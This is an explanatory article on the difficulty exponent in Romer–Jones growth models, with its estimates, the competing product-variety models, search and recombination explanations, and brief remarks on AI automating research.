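# How fast ideas get harder to find: the difficulty exponent in growth models and what it implies for AI research

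## Growth from ideas, and the equation for finding new ones

In economic models where growth comes from research, the difficulty exponent, often written β (beta), measures how much harder the next improvement becomes as technology advances. If β is zero, a research team of fixed size can keep raising productivity by the same percentage every year. If β is above zero, that percentage shrinks as technology improves, and the team has to grow to maintain the pace. The exponent comes from work that the economists Paul Romer and Charles Jones published in the 1990s. Researchers have since estimated it for whole economies, single technologies such as computer chips, and software.

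### Why ideas differ from other inputs

Most inputs to production are rival, meaning that one person's use leaves less for everyone else. An hour a surgeon spends on one patient is not available to another. Ideas are not rival. Thomas Jefferson made this point in an 1813 letter, quoted by Jones (2004) in *Growth and Ideas*: "he who lights his taper at mine, receives light without darkening me." Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, gives the example of oral rehydration therapy, a solution of salts and a little sugar in water that saves children with severe diarrhoea. Each packet of salts treats one child, but any number of parents and clinics can use the recipe at the same time.

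Economists call this property nonrivalry. A patent or a trade secret can still keep others from using a nonrival design for a time. Not everything in people's heads is nonrival. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, contrasts a design, which anyone can copy at trivial cost, with the ability to add. Training a second person to add costs as much as training the first, and neither person can be in two places at once.

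Because ideas are nonrival, a firm can double its output without doubling its ideas. Romer imagines a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive, then makes 100,000 drives a year with one factory and 100 workers. To double its output, the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it does not need to design the drive again. Suppose it had also doubled the engineering time, to 20,000 hours, and designed a 30-megabyte drive that the same factories could make. Doubling the factories, workers and design work would then triple the total storage produced. Doubling the rival inputs alone doubles output, and doubling the ideas as well more than doubles it. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

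Output per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per person. The code for the first spreadsheet made any number of workers more productive, whereas an extra computer helps only one. Capital such as machinery has to be divided among the people who use it, and adding more per worker brings diminishing returns, so capital alone cannot keep income per person growing forever.

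Nobody can count the useful ideas in an economy, so economists usually infer their effect from total factor productivity, the part of output that measured labour and capital do not explain. Suppose that an economy's workforce and capital stock both grow by 2% in a year. With no change in technology, output should also grow by 2%, by the same reasoning as in the example of the second factory. If output grows by 3%, the remaining 1% is growth in total factor productivity. The measure is crude because it also includes everything else that shifts output, such as better or worse use of existing resources.

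A is the level of technology. For a whole economy, it is usually total factor productivity; for a particular technology, it can be an engineering measure, such as the number of transistors on a chip or the efficiency of a program. S is research effort, measured as the number of researchers or, where only spending figures exist, as research spending divided by a wage.

### Growth rates and elasticities

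A growth rate is the change in a quantity divided by its starting level. If A rises from 100 to 102 in a year, it has grown by 2%. If it rises from 200 to 204, it has also grown by 2%, although the gain is twice as large. A steady growth rate therefore requires ever larger absolute gains. Because growth compounds, a quantity growing at 2% a year doubles in about 35 years and rises about twentyfold in 150 years. Income per person in the United States has grown at that pace for roughly 150 years.

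An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another changes by 1%. If a shop raises the price of bread by 1% and sells 2% fewer loaves, the elasticity of sales with respect to price is −2. If the elasticity is constant, the relation is a power law with the elasticity as its exponent. Doubling the price of bread would then multiply sales by 2 to the power of −2, or one quarter.

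The difficulty exponent is an elasticity of a growth rate, which is itself a percentage, so it is easy to confuse percent changes with percentage-point changes. A 1% fall in a growth rate of 2% a year takes it to 1.98%, not 1%.

### Romer's assumption

Romer's model of 1990 needed a rule for how research produces new ideas. In it, A is a count of designs for new goods, and research effort is the amount of human capital, meaning education and training, that people devote to research. Romer assumed that the number of new designs each year is proportional to research effort and also proportional to the stock of designs already in existence. Dividing both sides by A turns this into a statement about growth:

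growth rate of A = θ · S

Here θ (theta) is a constant. If a million researchers produce growth of 2% a year, two million produce 4% for as long as there are two million of them. A government subsidy that permanently increased the number of researchers would therefore permanently raise the growth rate, as Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) point out in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*.

An engineer today has the same years of training as one a century ago but can draw on everything engineers worked out in between, and so intuitively should achieve more. Romer made the much stronger assumption that an engineer's output of designs rises in exact proportion to the existing stock, so that ten times the knowledge makes each engineer ten times as productive. Romer acknowledged that proportionality made the algebra tractable and that unbounded growth was, in the paper's words, "more like an assumption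 than a result of the model". If research productivity rose less than proportionally, Romer noted, people would move from research into manufacturing, and growth would slow. Romer saw no sign in recent history that opportunities for research were diminishing, but regarded the matter as an empirical question that theory could not settle.

In a later review, Jones adds a theoretical objection. If a fixed number of researchers can produce a fixed percentage of growth every year, then income per person would rise in an economy with a constant population even if knowledge were as rival as machinery. This convenient assumption largely produces growth by itself, so nonrivalry, Romer's real discovery, hardly matters to the result.

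### The Jones equation

The empirical answer came from Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, who argued that the evidence from industrialised economies contradicted the prediction that a larger research effort brings faster growth. The resources going into research had grown exponentially, while productivity growth had been roughly level. Jones kept the structure of Romer's model and loosened the rule for producing ideas. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of ways to estimate such rules, give the general form:

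growth rate of A = θ · S^λ · A^(−β)

The constant θ sets the scale, and its value depends on the units used to measure A and S. Romer's rule is the special case in which λ is one and β is zero. If both exponents are zero, technology improves at the rate θ whatever anyone does, as in the older growth models that left technological progress unexplained.

The duplication exponent, λ (lambda), is the percentage by which the growth rate immediately rises when research effort rises by 1%. Suppose a million researchers produce growth of 2% a year and their number doubles overnight. If λ is one, growth doubles to 4%. If λ is 0.75, growth is multiplied by 2^0.75, or about 1.68, and rises only to 3.4%. Values below one make sense when several laboratories compete for the same patent and all but one waste their effort, or when the extra researchers are less able than the first. There is no agreed value.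 Bloom and colleagues mostly set λ to one, partly because measuring effort by spending already gives less weight to researchers who earn less. They mention that λ could exceed one because researchers benefit from each other's company. They also suspect that a sudden doubling of effort would cause more duplication than the same increase spread over many years.

The difficulty exponent β determines how much growth slows as the level of technology, A, rises. With research effort fixed, a 1% rise in A lowers its growth rate by β%. Suppose a million researchers raise A by 2% a year, and their number stays constant until A has doubled. Growth will by then have slowed to 1.4% a year if β is 0.5, to 1% if β is 1, and to 0.25% if β is 3. Equivalently, with fixed effort, each doubling of A takes 2^β times as long as the one before.

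Much of the literature uses a different symbol for the same thing. Jones originally wrote the equation for the absolute number of new ideas, and not for percentage growth, with A raised to the power φ (phi):

new ideas per year = θ · S^λ · A^φ

Dividing by A to get a growth rate lowers the exponent on A by one, so β = 1 − φ. The table lists the cases. Its last column shows how many years the first and second doublings of A would take if research effort were fixed and growth started at 2% a year.

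| β | φ | Absolute gains from a fixed effort as A rises | Percentage growth from a fixed effort | First and second doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below zero | Above one | Rise faster than A | Speeds up | 29 and 21 years (β = −0.5) |
| Zero (Romer) | One | Rise in proportion to A | Stays constant | 35 and 35 years |
| Between zero and one | Between zero and one | Rise more slowly than A | Slows down | 41 and 59 years (β = 0.5) |
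| Above one | Below zero | Fall | Slows down sharply | 117 and 933 years (β = 3) |

When β is one, past discoveries make it neither easier nor harder to add a given amount to A. The same team therefore adds the same amount every year, which is a shrinking share of A.

If β is positive, a constant number of researchers can't sustain exponential growth, but old ideas can still be a great help in finding new ones as long as β is below one. Suppose that β is 0.5, A is 100, and a team raises A by 2% a year, or 2 units. When A reaches 400, the same team raises it by only 1% a year, but that is 4 units. Each researcher now adds twice as much to technology as before, thanks to the knowledge that earlier researchers left behind, even though percentage growth has halved. Jones's *Growth and Ideas* calls this help from earlier knowledge "standing on shoulders" and uses the term whenever φ is above zero,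 meaning that β is below one. For φ below zero, the same chapter compares research to fishing in a pond stocked with 100 fish, where every catch makes the next one harder.

The phrase "ideas are getting harder to find" can cause the same confusion. Bloom and colleagues count ideas in proportional units, so one idea raises productivity by a given percentage rather than a given amount. They concede that this definition is convenient, and that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would have been a more accurate title in some ways. Their main measure, research productivity, is therefore the growth rate of A divided by research effort. If a million researchers once produced 2% growth a year and the same growth now takes two million, research productivity has halved. Under Romer's assumption, research productivity would never change. In the Jones equation with λ equal to one, it is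 θ · A^(−β), and falls by β% for every 1% that technology advances.

β may change over time, so treating it as constant is a simplification, though a milder one than treating it as zero. In the 2019 review, Jones compares research to diamond mining, where rich veins alternate with poor ones and the total supply is finite. Ideas could be easy to find for a while and then hard, or the reverse, and a single exponent would describe such a history badly.

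The ratio of the two exponents, r = λ/β, is called the returns to research. Suppose research effort doubles and stays at its new level. The growth rate of A immediately rises by a factor of 2^λ, then falls as A rises, returning to its old level once A has doubled λ/β times. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, r is 2, so technology doubles twice, a fourfold rise, before growth returns to its old rate. If λ is still 1 but β is 3, r is one third, and technology rises by only about 26%. When effort and technology both grow at constant rates, r also equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of S.

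The ratio r matters for AI because when AI systems do AI research, improvements in their software add to research effort, so a rise in A raises S. In the simplest case, each round of improvement then arrives faster than the last if r is above one, and slower if r is below one.

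## Why steady growth has needed ever more researchers

After 1950 the number of researchers in rich countries multiplied, yet growth did not speed up. Jones (1995) used this to argue against Romer's equation in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, and introduced the difficulty exponent in a companion paper.

### Jones's argument

Romer's model predicts that a lasting increase in research effort brings a lasting increase in growth. Two other influential models of the early 1990s, by Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman and by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, predict the same. All three assumed a constant population, which kept growth steady. If the population grows and a constant fraction of people do research, the equation makes growth accelerate without end.

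The number of scientists and engineers working in research and development in the United States grew from fewer than 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million about four decades later. In Japan it grew from about 120,000 in 1965 to over 400,000 in 1987. It also rose steeply in France and Germany, and research spending grew in much the same way.

Growth did not rise with the number of researchers. US income per person grew by 1.81% a year between 1880 and 1929 and by 1.75% a year between 1929 and 1987. Extending the trend of the 50 years before 1929 would have overestimated income per person in 1987 by only about 5%. Total factor productivity is closer to what the equation describes. Its growth rate had no clear trend in the United States or Germany in the decades before 1988, and it fell in France and Japan. Jones estimated how productivity growth responds to the number of researchers, with and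 without a delay, and found that the long-run response was zero or negative.

Under Romer's equation, a fivefold increase in researchers should have raised a growth rate of 2% to 10%. The data are noisy, and Jones's 95% confidence interval for the change in average US growth between 1880–1929 and 1950–1987 runs from a fall of 1.7 percentage points to a rise of 1.9. The data therefore can't rule out a rough doubling of growth, but they do rule out a fivefold rise.

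The equation could still hold if something else had held growth down by just the right amount. Jones found this implausible because research effort was growing exponentially, so the offsetting force would have had to grow exponentially too. Defenders of the equation could also object that countries learn from one another, so US growth depends partly on research done elsewhere. Jones accepted that the right unit might be the whole industrialised world. But research effort rose in all four countries, so adding them together does not explain why growth stayed steady.

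The pattern continues in later data. Bloom and colleagues estimate that US research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, or 4.3% a year, while research productivity fell by a factor of 41. Most of that fall reflects the growth in effort, and slower productivity growth accounts for a factor of less than two.

The argument shows that β cannot be zero if S is an economy's total research effort. It does not show how large β is or whether total effort is the right quantity to use for S.

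### Growth on a balanced path

A positive β reconciles rising effort with steady growth. The Jones equation is

growth rate of A = θ · S^λ · A^(−β)

On a balanced growth path, A and S each grow at a constant percentage rate. The left-hand side is then constant, so the right-hand side must be constant too. When S grows by 1%, S^λ grows by λ%. When A grows by 1%, A^(−β) shrinks by β%. These effects cancel only if λ times the growth of S equals β times the growth of A. Since r = λ/β, this means that

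growth of A = r · growth of S

The growth rate of technology therefore depends on how fast research effort grows, not on how large it is. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) takes a value of about 0.32 for r in the US economy from the published version of Bloom and colleagues' study. If λ is one, that corresponds to a β of about 3.1. With effort growing at 4.3% a year, A grows at 0.32 times 4.3%, or about 1.4% a year. At that pace, doubling A takes 50 years and an almost ninefold increase in research effort.

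Research effort can outgrow the population for a while, as a larger share of people go into research, but that share cannot exceed 100%. In the long run, the number of researchers cannot grow faster than the population, so technology grows at r times the rate of population growth. Economists call such models semi-endogenous because the growth comes from research that people choose to do, but its long-run rate depends on population growth, which the model takes as given.

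Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, argues that better education cannot substitute indefinitely for more researchers. If each year of schooling makes a researcher 5% more productive and everyone gets 20 years of it, researchers are more productive by a fixed multiple, which stops growing when schooling does. The economist Robert Lucas proposed a model in which skills grow exponentially, but it requires a child whose parents are twice as skilled as another child's to learn twice as much per hour. Jones sees essentially no evidence for that.

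The Jones equation also describes economies that are not on a balanced path. Multiplying both sides of it by β · A^β turns the left-hand side into the rate of change of A^β and removes A from the right-hand side. Adding up over time then gives

A(t)^β = A(0)^β + β · θ · (the sum of S^λ over the time between)

If λ is one, the sum is the number of researcher-years worked, and the technology level A raised to the power β rises linearly with that total. Under Romer's assumption, the logarithm of A rises linearly with it instead.

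### Level effects and growth effects

Suppose a government doubles research effort overnight, and effort then keeps growing at 4.3% a year from that higher level. With λ equal to one and r equal to 0.32, the growth rate of A jumps from 1.4% to 2.8%. But because A now rises faster, ideas become harder to find sooner, and growth falls back to 1.8% after 16 years and 1.5% after 50. After 50 years, A is 22% higher than it would have been without the extra effort. The gap eventually settles at about 25%, since 2^0.32 is about 1.25.

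Economists call a permanent gap of this kind a level effect. A growth effect is a permanent change in the growth rate, which would widen the gap every year. A permanent research subsidy has a growth effect in Romer's model but only a level effect in Jones's, though that effect is large and takes decades to arrive. Jones's model therefore drops the claim that policy can permanently change the growth rate, which he called the hallmark of the new growth theories. He thought this might be necessary to fit the data, since nothing in a century of US history appeared to have changed the growth rate permanently.

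In the example, growth returns smoothly to its old rate. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) shows that growth can be much less smooth if knowledge also goes out of date. In its model, a fixed fraction of existing knowledge becomes obsolete each period, and a fixed share of output pays for research. More knowledge may make new ideas harder to find, but it also raises output and hence the research budget. If more knowledge does not, on balance, reduce the number of new ideas, and returns to investment diminish strongly enough, the economy reaches balanced growth from any starting point.

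A strongly negative net effect (a β well above one) can make knowledge overshoot its balanced path. New ideas then become too scarce to make up for obsolescence, so the stock of knowledge falls below the path, discoveries become easy again, and the cycle repeats. Le Van and colleagues prove that such cycles exist in a special case of their model. They describe the parameter values in their most complex examples as a stress test of the theory, not as estimates for a real economy. In the plain Jones equation, ideas never become obsolete, so A cannot fall and these cycles do not arise.

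### The reply from product variety

In 1998 and 1999, Elias Dinopoulos and Peter Thompson, Pietro Peretto, Alwyn Young, and Peter Howitt published models that kept β at zero and still fitted Jones's facts. In these models, research improves particular products, and a larger economy has more products to improve, so growth depends on research effort per product rather than total research effort.

*Growth without Scale Effects* (Young, 1998) drew on the work of Seabury Gilfillan, a museum curator who studied the history of merchant shipping. Gilfillan observed in 1935 that inventors often find many different solutions to the same problem. James Watt devised a linkage to guide a piston rod, and Gilfillan found 20 ways to do the same job in a book published in 1901. Another book listed 18 radically different methods of contraception.

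A larger market makes invention more profitable. In Young's model, firms enter with new products until the extra profit is gone. Each firm then has no more reason than before to improve its own product. Total research rises, but firms spread it over more products.

For example, suppose that a million researchers work on 1,000 product lines, with 1,000 researchers on each. If the population, the number of researchers and the number of product lines all double, each line still has 1,000 researchers and improves at the same rate. In symbols,

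growth rate of A = θ · (S/Q)^λ

where Q is the number of product lines. If Q is proportional to population, S/Q depends only on the share of people who do research. A constant share then sustains constant growth, even in a population that does not grow, and a higher share raises growth permanently. The variety models are therefore fully endogenous. Much of the literature calls them Schumpeterian.

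The table compares the three kinds of model, with λ equal to one.

| Change | Romer's model | Jones's model | Variety models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population doubles, with the same share in research | Growth rate of A doubles permanently | Level of A rises, growth rate returns to normal | Growth rate of A does not change |
| Share of people in research doubles | Growth rate doubles permanently | Level rises, growth rate returns to normal | Growth rate doubles permanently |
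| Population and research share stay constant | Steady growth | Growth fades towards zero | Steady growth |

A larger population is still better off in Young's model because consumers have more products to choose from, but this is a level effect. Young saw the fading growth in the last row as a weakness of Jones's model, which he thought had eliminated the effect of scale on growth only by eliminating long-run growth itself.

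### Does the reply depend on a coincidence?

Jones (1998), in *Growth*, objected that the variety models work only for exact parameter values. Let k be the percentage by which the number of product lines rises when the population rises by 1%. The models work only if k is one. If k is below one, product lines grow more slowly than the population, so research effort per line keeps rising and growth accelerates, as in Romer's model. If k is above one, effort per line keeps falling and products eventually stop improving. Growth then comes only from new varieties and is proportional to population growth, as in Jones's own model. The variety models also require β to be exactly zero within each product line. Jones later called these two requirements a double knife-edge.

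The objection is strongest over very long periods. If k is 0.9 and the population quadruples, effort per line rises by only 15%, and annual growth rises from 2% to 2.3%. A model with a slightly wrong value of k could therefore describe a century of growth quite well.

Supporters of the variety models also offer economic reasons for the exact values. In Young's model, k is one because firms keep entering until the extra profit is gone. But this result depends on a convenient assumption about how buyers choose between products, and Young points out that a larger economy could even grow more slowly. Ha and Howitt (2006), in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*, explain why β might be zero within a product line. As technology advances, researchers get more and better equipment, which makes them more efficient and can offset the growing complexity of their problems.

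Jones's model also makes an exact assumption, that population growth is proportional to population. Jones answers that population growth is a historical fact, and that living things reproduce in proportion to their number, as when one cell becomes two and then four. Nothing comparable makes the production of new ideas proportional to the existing stock. Reproduction is a good reason to expect exponential population growth when birth rates are high and constant, but it does not guarantee that the population will keep growing.

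### Testing the two families

In the semi-endogenous models, steady productivity growth requires research effort to grow at a steady rate, while the variety models require only a steady research share. Ha and Howitt compared these requirements with US data for 1950 to 2000, when productivity growth had no overall trend. The number of researchers kept rising, but its growth rate fell by more than two thirds, both in the United States alone and in the five leading industrial economies together. US research spending stayed between 2.1% and 2.9% of output in every year from 1957 to 2000. Both the slower growth in researchers and the stable spending share favour the variety models.

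Ha and Howitt also ran a test for cointegration. Two series that drift upwards are cointegrated if some fixed combination of them does not drift. If the Jones equation holds and productivity growth is steady, the logarithm of A minus r times the logarithm of S should not drift. They found no sign of such a relation, though they acknowledge that failing to detect one does not prove that none exists. In the variety models, the research share itself should not drift, and all seven of Ha and Howitt's measures of it passed the test.

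Finally, they fitted both models to data ending in 1980, 1985, 1990 or 1995 and used them to forecast productivity up to 2000. The semi-endogenous model's average error was almost twice the other model's, because it kept predicting a slowdown that did not happen.

The results are less decisive than they look. When Ha and Howitt fitted the models to the whole period, neither did much better than a straight line. The research share is also flat only because it includes space and defence programmes, which made up more than half of US research spending in some years. Without them, the share rises steadily and the growth rate of the research workforce no longer falls significantly. The simple trends then support Jones's model, although the forecasts and most of the cointegration tests still support the variety models. Ha and Howitt prefer to include these programmes because much of the modern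 computer and aeronautics industries grew out of military research.

Another difficulty is that growth adjusts slowly. In the example of doubled research effort, growth was still slightly above its lasting rate after 50 years, so a 50-year sample may be too short to reveal a long-run relation. Ha and Howitt concede this, but reply that a theory with such long delays would be untestable and of little use for policy. Their data also end in 2000, during a productivity revival that the economist Robert Gordon, cited by Bloom and colleagues, considers temporary.

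Madsen (2008), in *Semi-Endogenous Versus Schumpeterian Growth Models*, extended the comparison to international data. *An empirical note on R & D growth models with regional implications* (2011) used US data from 1960 to 2007 and again found support for the variety models.

More recent tests in Herzer's *Semi-endogenous versus Schumpeterian growth models* (2020), however, strongly favour semi-endogenous growth. Herzer first reviewed 17 tests and found much support for the variety models, but also at least one weakness in every study. Some studies used patent counts to measure knowledge, and some filled gaps in the research data by interpolation. Others tested whether the research share drifts using methods that can wrongly suggest it does not. Herzer designed the new tests to avoid these problems, and they cover the United States and 19 other industrialised countries from 1980 to 2014.

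Kruse-Andersen (2023), in *Testing R&D-Based Endogenous Growth Models*, built a general model that includes both families as special cases and estimated it on US data for 1953 to 2018. The estimates are evidence against the fully endogenous models and suggest that past discoveries make even absolute gains harder, which would mean that β is above one.

The newer studies include years of slower growth that came after Ha and Howitt's study, and on balance they make a positive β more likely. But the results have varied with the years covered and the definition of research, and β is hard to estimate from series that all trend upwards. Bloom and colleagues provide more direct evidence by finding that research productivity falls for individual products, where the variety models assume it is constant.

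### How much past growth was temporary

If the semi-endogenous account is right, most US growth since 1950 came from changes that cannot continue forever. Jones attributes about 20% of it to population growth and more than 80% to rising education, a rising share of people in research around the world, and a decline in misallocation, meaning that less labor and capital was used where it produced less than it could have elsewhere. Education and skills account for about a quarter of US growth in recent decades. People cannot spend their whole lives at school, for example, and not everyone can be a researcher. *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones 2002) had already concluded from rising education and research intensity that the US economy was far from its steady state.

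Growth can therefore look steady even when it comes from a series of one-off gains. Income per person has grown by about 2% a year. Roughly a fifth of that, or 0.4% a year, would remain if the temporary sources ran out while the population kept growing at its past rate. The 2017 working-paper version of *Testing R&D-Based Endogenous Growth Models* similarly forecasts that US output per worker will eventually grow by between zero and 1.1% a year.

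Population growth may slow down or turn negative, and the formula for accumulated effort shows what would happen to technology if research effort stopped growing as a result. Suppose that effort becomes constant when A is growing at 1.4% a year, with λ equal to one and r equal to 0.32. Each year of research still adds the same amount to A^β, so technology keeps improving, but ever more slowly. Growth halves to 0.7% after about 23 years and is below 0.3% after a century, by which time A has risen by 70%. If effort had continued to grow at 4.3% a year, A would have roughly quadrupled over the same century.

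A shrinking research workforce has a more drastic effect. If effort falls by 1% a year, all future research adds up to only 100 years of work at the initial level, so technology approaches a ceiling 70% above where it started.

Jones describes two developments that could keep research effort growing for longer. One is finding talent that earlier generations missed because China and India were poor and because barriers discouraged women from becoming inventors. This pool of talent is large but finite. The other is AI, which could replace people in research and so let research effort grow even if the population does not.

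## What could make ideas harder to find

The Jones equation describes how much research slows as technology advances, but not why. Economists have proposed several explanations. Very good techniques may be rare, so each record is harder to beat than the last. Or researchers may have more and more to learn before they can contribute. The right explanation matters because some imply a constant β and others a β that rises over time. The explanations also differ in which researchers they apply to. A researcher who had read everything and never aged would have nothing left to study, but would still need to find a technique better than the best existing one.

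### Searching for a better technique

Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, treats research as a search for better ways to produce a good. Researchers find new techniques at a constant rate, and the productivity of each technique is a random draw from a probability distribution. Producers use only the best technique found so far, so a new technique that is less productive is worthless. The technology level A is the productivity of the best technique.

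If researchers have made N draws, the chance that the next one sets a record is about 1/N, whatever the distribution, because each draw is equally likely to be the best. Charles Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, compares this to temperature records. If the climate does not change, the chance of a record tomorrow after 1,000 days of measurements is about one in 1,000.

The distribution determines how high the record is after N draws. In Kortum's key case it is a Pareto distribution, which economists also use to describe wealth and the sizes of cities. If the lowest possible productivity is 1, the chance that a draw exceeds x is x^(−α). The exponent α is the tail index, and a higher α makes very good techniques rarer. If α is 3, one draw in eight exceeds 2, one in 64 exceeds 4, and one in 512 exceeds 8.

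The chance of beating the current record is therefore A^(−α), and it is also about 1/N. Setting the two equal gives

A = N^(1/α)

If α is 3, doubling A takes eight times as many accumulated draws. Luck moves the record for any single good above or below this value, but it averages out over many goods.

If each researcher makes one draw a year, N rises by S each year, so its growth rate is S/N, or S · A^(−α). Because N equals A^α, N grows α times as fast as A. Dividing by α gives

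growth rate of A = (1/α) · S · A^(−α)

This is the Jones equation with β equal to α and λ equal to one. The previous section's value of about 3.1 for the US economy would mean that about one in nine techniques that beat a given level of productivity also beats twice that level.

β is constant in this case because a Pareto distribution has the same shape from every starting point. If α is 3, a technique that beats the record beats it by 50% on average, however high the record already is, as the lecture note *Innovation as a search process* shows. Records become rarer as technology advances, but not smaller.

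Kortum wanted to explain why patenting and productivity growth in the United States had stayed roughly constant over four decades while research employment rose sixfold. In the model, only a record earns a patent, so the number of patents a year is proportional to S/N. If research effort grows by 4% a year for long enough, N also grows by 4% a year and S/N settles at 0.04. Each good then gets a new patent every 25 years on average. This holds for any distribution, but a constant flow of patents produces steady growth only if the average patent is a constant percentage improvement. *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum 1994), an earlier version of the article, proves that only a Pareto distribution keeps the range of percentage improvements the same at every level of technology.

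The 1994 version also shows that the model is hard to fit to data. Statistical studies at the time generally found that a 1% larger stock of past research raised productivity by less than 0.1%, which would put α above ten. Kortum calculated that, with values like these, industrial research would account for only 10–20% of productivity growth.

### When very good techniques are rarer still

Many common distributions have thinner tails than the Pareto. In an exponential distribution, for example, the chance that a draw exceeds x is e^(−x). Setting this equal to 1/N gives A = ln N, so each doubling of N adds about 0.69 to A. Reaching A = 10 takes about 22,000 draws, and reaching A = 20 takes about 485 million. If research effort grows at a constant rate, A eventually rises by a constant amount each year, so its percentage growth falls toward zero.

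The growth rate of A in this case is S · e^(−A)/A, and a 1% rise in A lowers that rate by (A + 1)%. β is therefore 11 when A is 10, and 21 when A is 20. The table compares this with other distributions that Charles Jones considers, ordered from the thickest tail to the thinnest.

| Distribution of techniques | How the best of N draws grows | β | What N must do for A to grow steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
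| Log-Pareto, index one | Like e^N | Zero | Rise by a constant amount each year |
| Pareto, index α | Like N^(1/α) | α | Rise by a constant percentage each year |
| Lognormal | Like e^√(ln N) | Rises slowly with A | Rise by a percentage that increases steadily |
| Exponential | Like ln N | A + 1 | Rise by a percentage that itself grows exponentially |
| Gompertz | Like ln(ln N) | Rises exponentially with A | Rise faster still |

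The first row reproduces Romer's model. Charles Jones regards this distribution as illustrative rather than realistic, because it would imply much more inequality in firm sizes than exists.

Nobody can sample the techniques that remain undiscovered, so the main argument for a Pareto tail is that it produces steady growth. Over a limited range, a lognormal tail can look much like a Pareto tail, so β could seem constant for decades while slowly rising.

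The distribution might also shift, because, as *Innovation as a search process* points out, researchers learn from each advance to look for better techniques than they could have thought of before. If the worst technique they might draw improves in proportion to A, the chance of a record never falls, and β is zero. If it improves by only 0.5% for each 1% rise in A, β is half of α. Kortum left such learning out of the 1994 version of his model to keep it simple, not because he thought it unimportant. β therefore depends both on how rare good techniques are and on how much existing knowledge helps researchers find them.

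A researcher who had read everything might search more cleverly than a specialist. But better techniques would be just as rare, so this source of difficulty would remain.

### Combining existing ideas

Many inventions combine existing things. Gutenberg's printing press combined movable type, paper, ink, advances in metallurgy and a wine press. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, compares research to an agricultural station that crosses existing plants to breed new ones, which it can then cross again. A hundred ideas can form 4,950 pairs, and 200 ideas can form 19,900, so the number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of ideas. Weitzman concludes that people's ability to turn this abundance into something usable ultimately limits growth more than their ability to generate new ideas does.

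Charles Jones added recombination to Kortum's search model. If a recipe can include or leave out each of M ingredients, there are 2^M possible recipes, which is 1,024 for ten ingredients and just over a million for 20. If researchers evaluate all of them and productivity follows an exponential distribution, the best recipe's productivity is about ln(2^M), or 0.69 · M. Technology therefore rises in proportion to the number of ingredients. The number of recipes drawn grows so fast that technology can grow steadily even when the productivity distribution has a thin tail.

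Suppose each researcher adds a fixed number of ingredients a year. A then rises by an amount proportional to S, so its growth rate is proportional to S/A, and β is one. If productivity follows a normal distribution, whose tail is thinner, A grows like the square root of M, and β is two. Jones also allows old ingredients to help researchers evaluate new ones, which lowers β. Recombination can thus make β constant without a Pareto tail, but not for every distribution, and it does not generally make β zero. With a lognormal distribution, growth accelerates without limit, and with a Gompertz distribution it still fades.

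The weak point is the number of recipes researchers must evaluate. The 21st ingredient adds a million recipes, and the 31st adds a billion. If every recipe took a fixed amount of work to test, N would again be proportional to accumulated research, and a thin tail would halt growth. Jones replies that researchers can quickly dismiss most combinations, such as the economist George Akerlof's "chicken ice cream". Chess grandmasters similarly find good moves without examining every line of play. A researcher who knew every field would see combinations that no specialist would think of, but would still have to test the promising ones.

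Patents offer some evidence for the combination model. In Kortum's model the flow of patents is constant, and US inventors did receive about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. In the combination model, each new record is a smaller percentage improvement than the last, so steady growth needs more and more of them. By 2019, US inventors were receiving 186,000 patents a year, and the total including foreign inventors was 390,000. Changes in patent law could explain part of the rise. But the number of breakthrough patents, which other researchers identified by comparing the texts of earlier and later patents, rose more than twentyfold over the 20th century. It collapsed during the Second World War and changed little between 1950 and 1980. Jones concludes that the evidence favours combinations, though none of the measures is good.

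One problem with the combination model is that each record is only slightly better than the one before, so differences in productivity between products shrink over time, and so do the profits from having the best technique. In reality, neither the differences nor the profits have vanished, and falling profits would leave firms with less and less reason to do research.

AI could change which combinations firms try. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models firms that choose how far apart the ideas they combine should be. Distant combinations succeed less often but bring larger advances and open up more opportunities for others. AI makes all combinations easier, and distant ones most of all. But it also helps competitors replace a successful innovator sooner, especially after a distant breakthrough has opened up more opportunities for them. As AI takes over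 more research tasks, firms may therefore combine more distant ideas at first and closer ones later. The model shows that easier recombination need not lead to more radical research. It does not explain a positive β, because research in the model does not get harder as knowledge accumulates.

### The burden of knowledge

*The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (Jones 2008) argues that as knowledge accumulates, new researchers have more to learn before they can add to it. They can train for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or they can learn a narrower field and rely on colleagues for the rest. Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor, for example, worked out the architecture of the microprocessor but did not know how to turn it into a working chip. They needed Federico Faggin, who may have been the only person in the world who did.

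Benjamin Jones looked for these changes in 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999, and found birth dates for about 56,000 inventors in public records. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and it increased in all 36 technology categories. Among people who first patented between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. Inventors who worked alone became about 6% less likely per decade to switch fields between patents, which suggests they were specialising more. The NBER's *Great Inventions Come Later in Life* summarises a related study by Jones, which found that the average age at which Nobel laureates and great inventors did their most important work rose by five or six years over a century.

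Teams are also larger in fields where patents build on more earlier patents. Drug patents have an average of 2.91 inventors, and patents for amusement devices have 1.41. But the average age at first patent is about 29 in 31 of the 36 categories. Benjamin Jones's explanation is that fewer people would enter a field if it demanded more training for the same income, so researchers in fields with more to learn train for about as long as anyone else but learn a narrower part of the subject.

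Later starts alone cannot explain much of the slowdown. Starting 0.66 years later shortens a 40-year career by less than 2%, while the 41-fold fall in US research productivity that Bloom and colleagues found amounts to about 40% per decade. If the burden of knowledge explains much of that fall, it must do so mainly by narrowing what each researcher can do, which is harder to measure.

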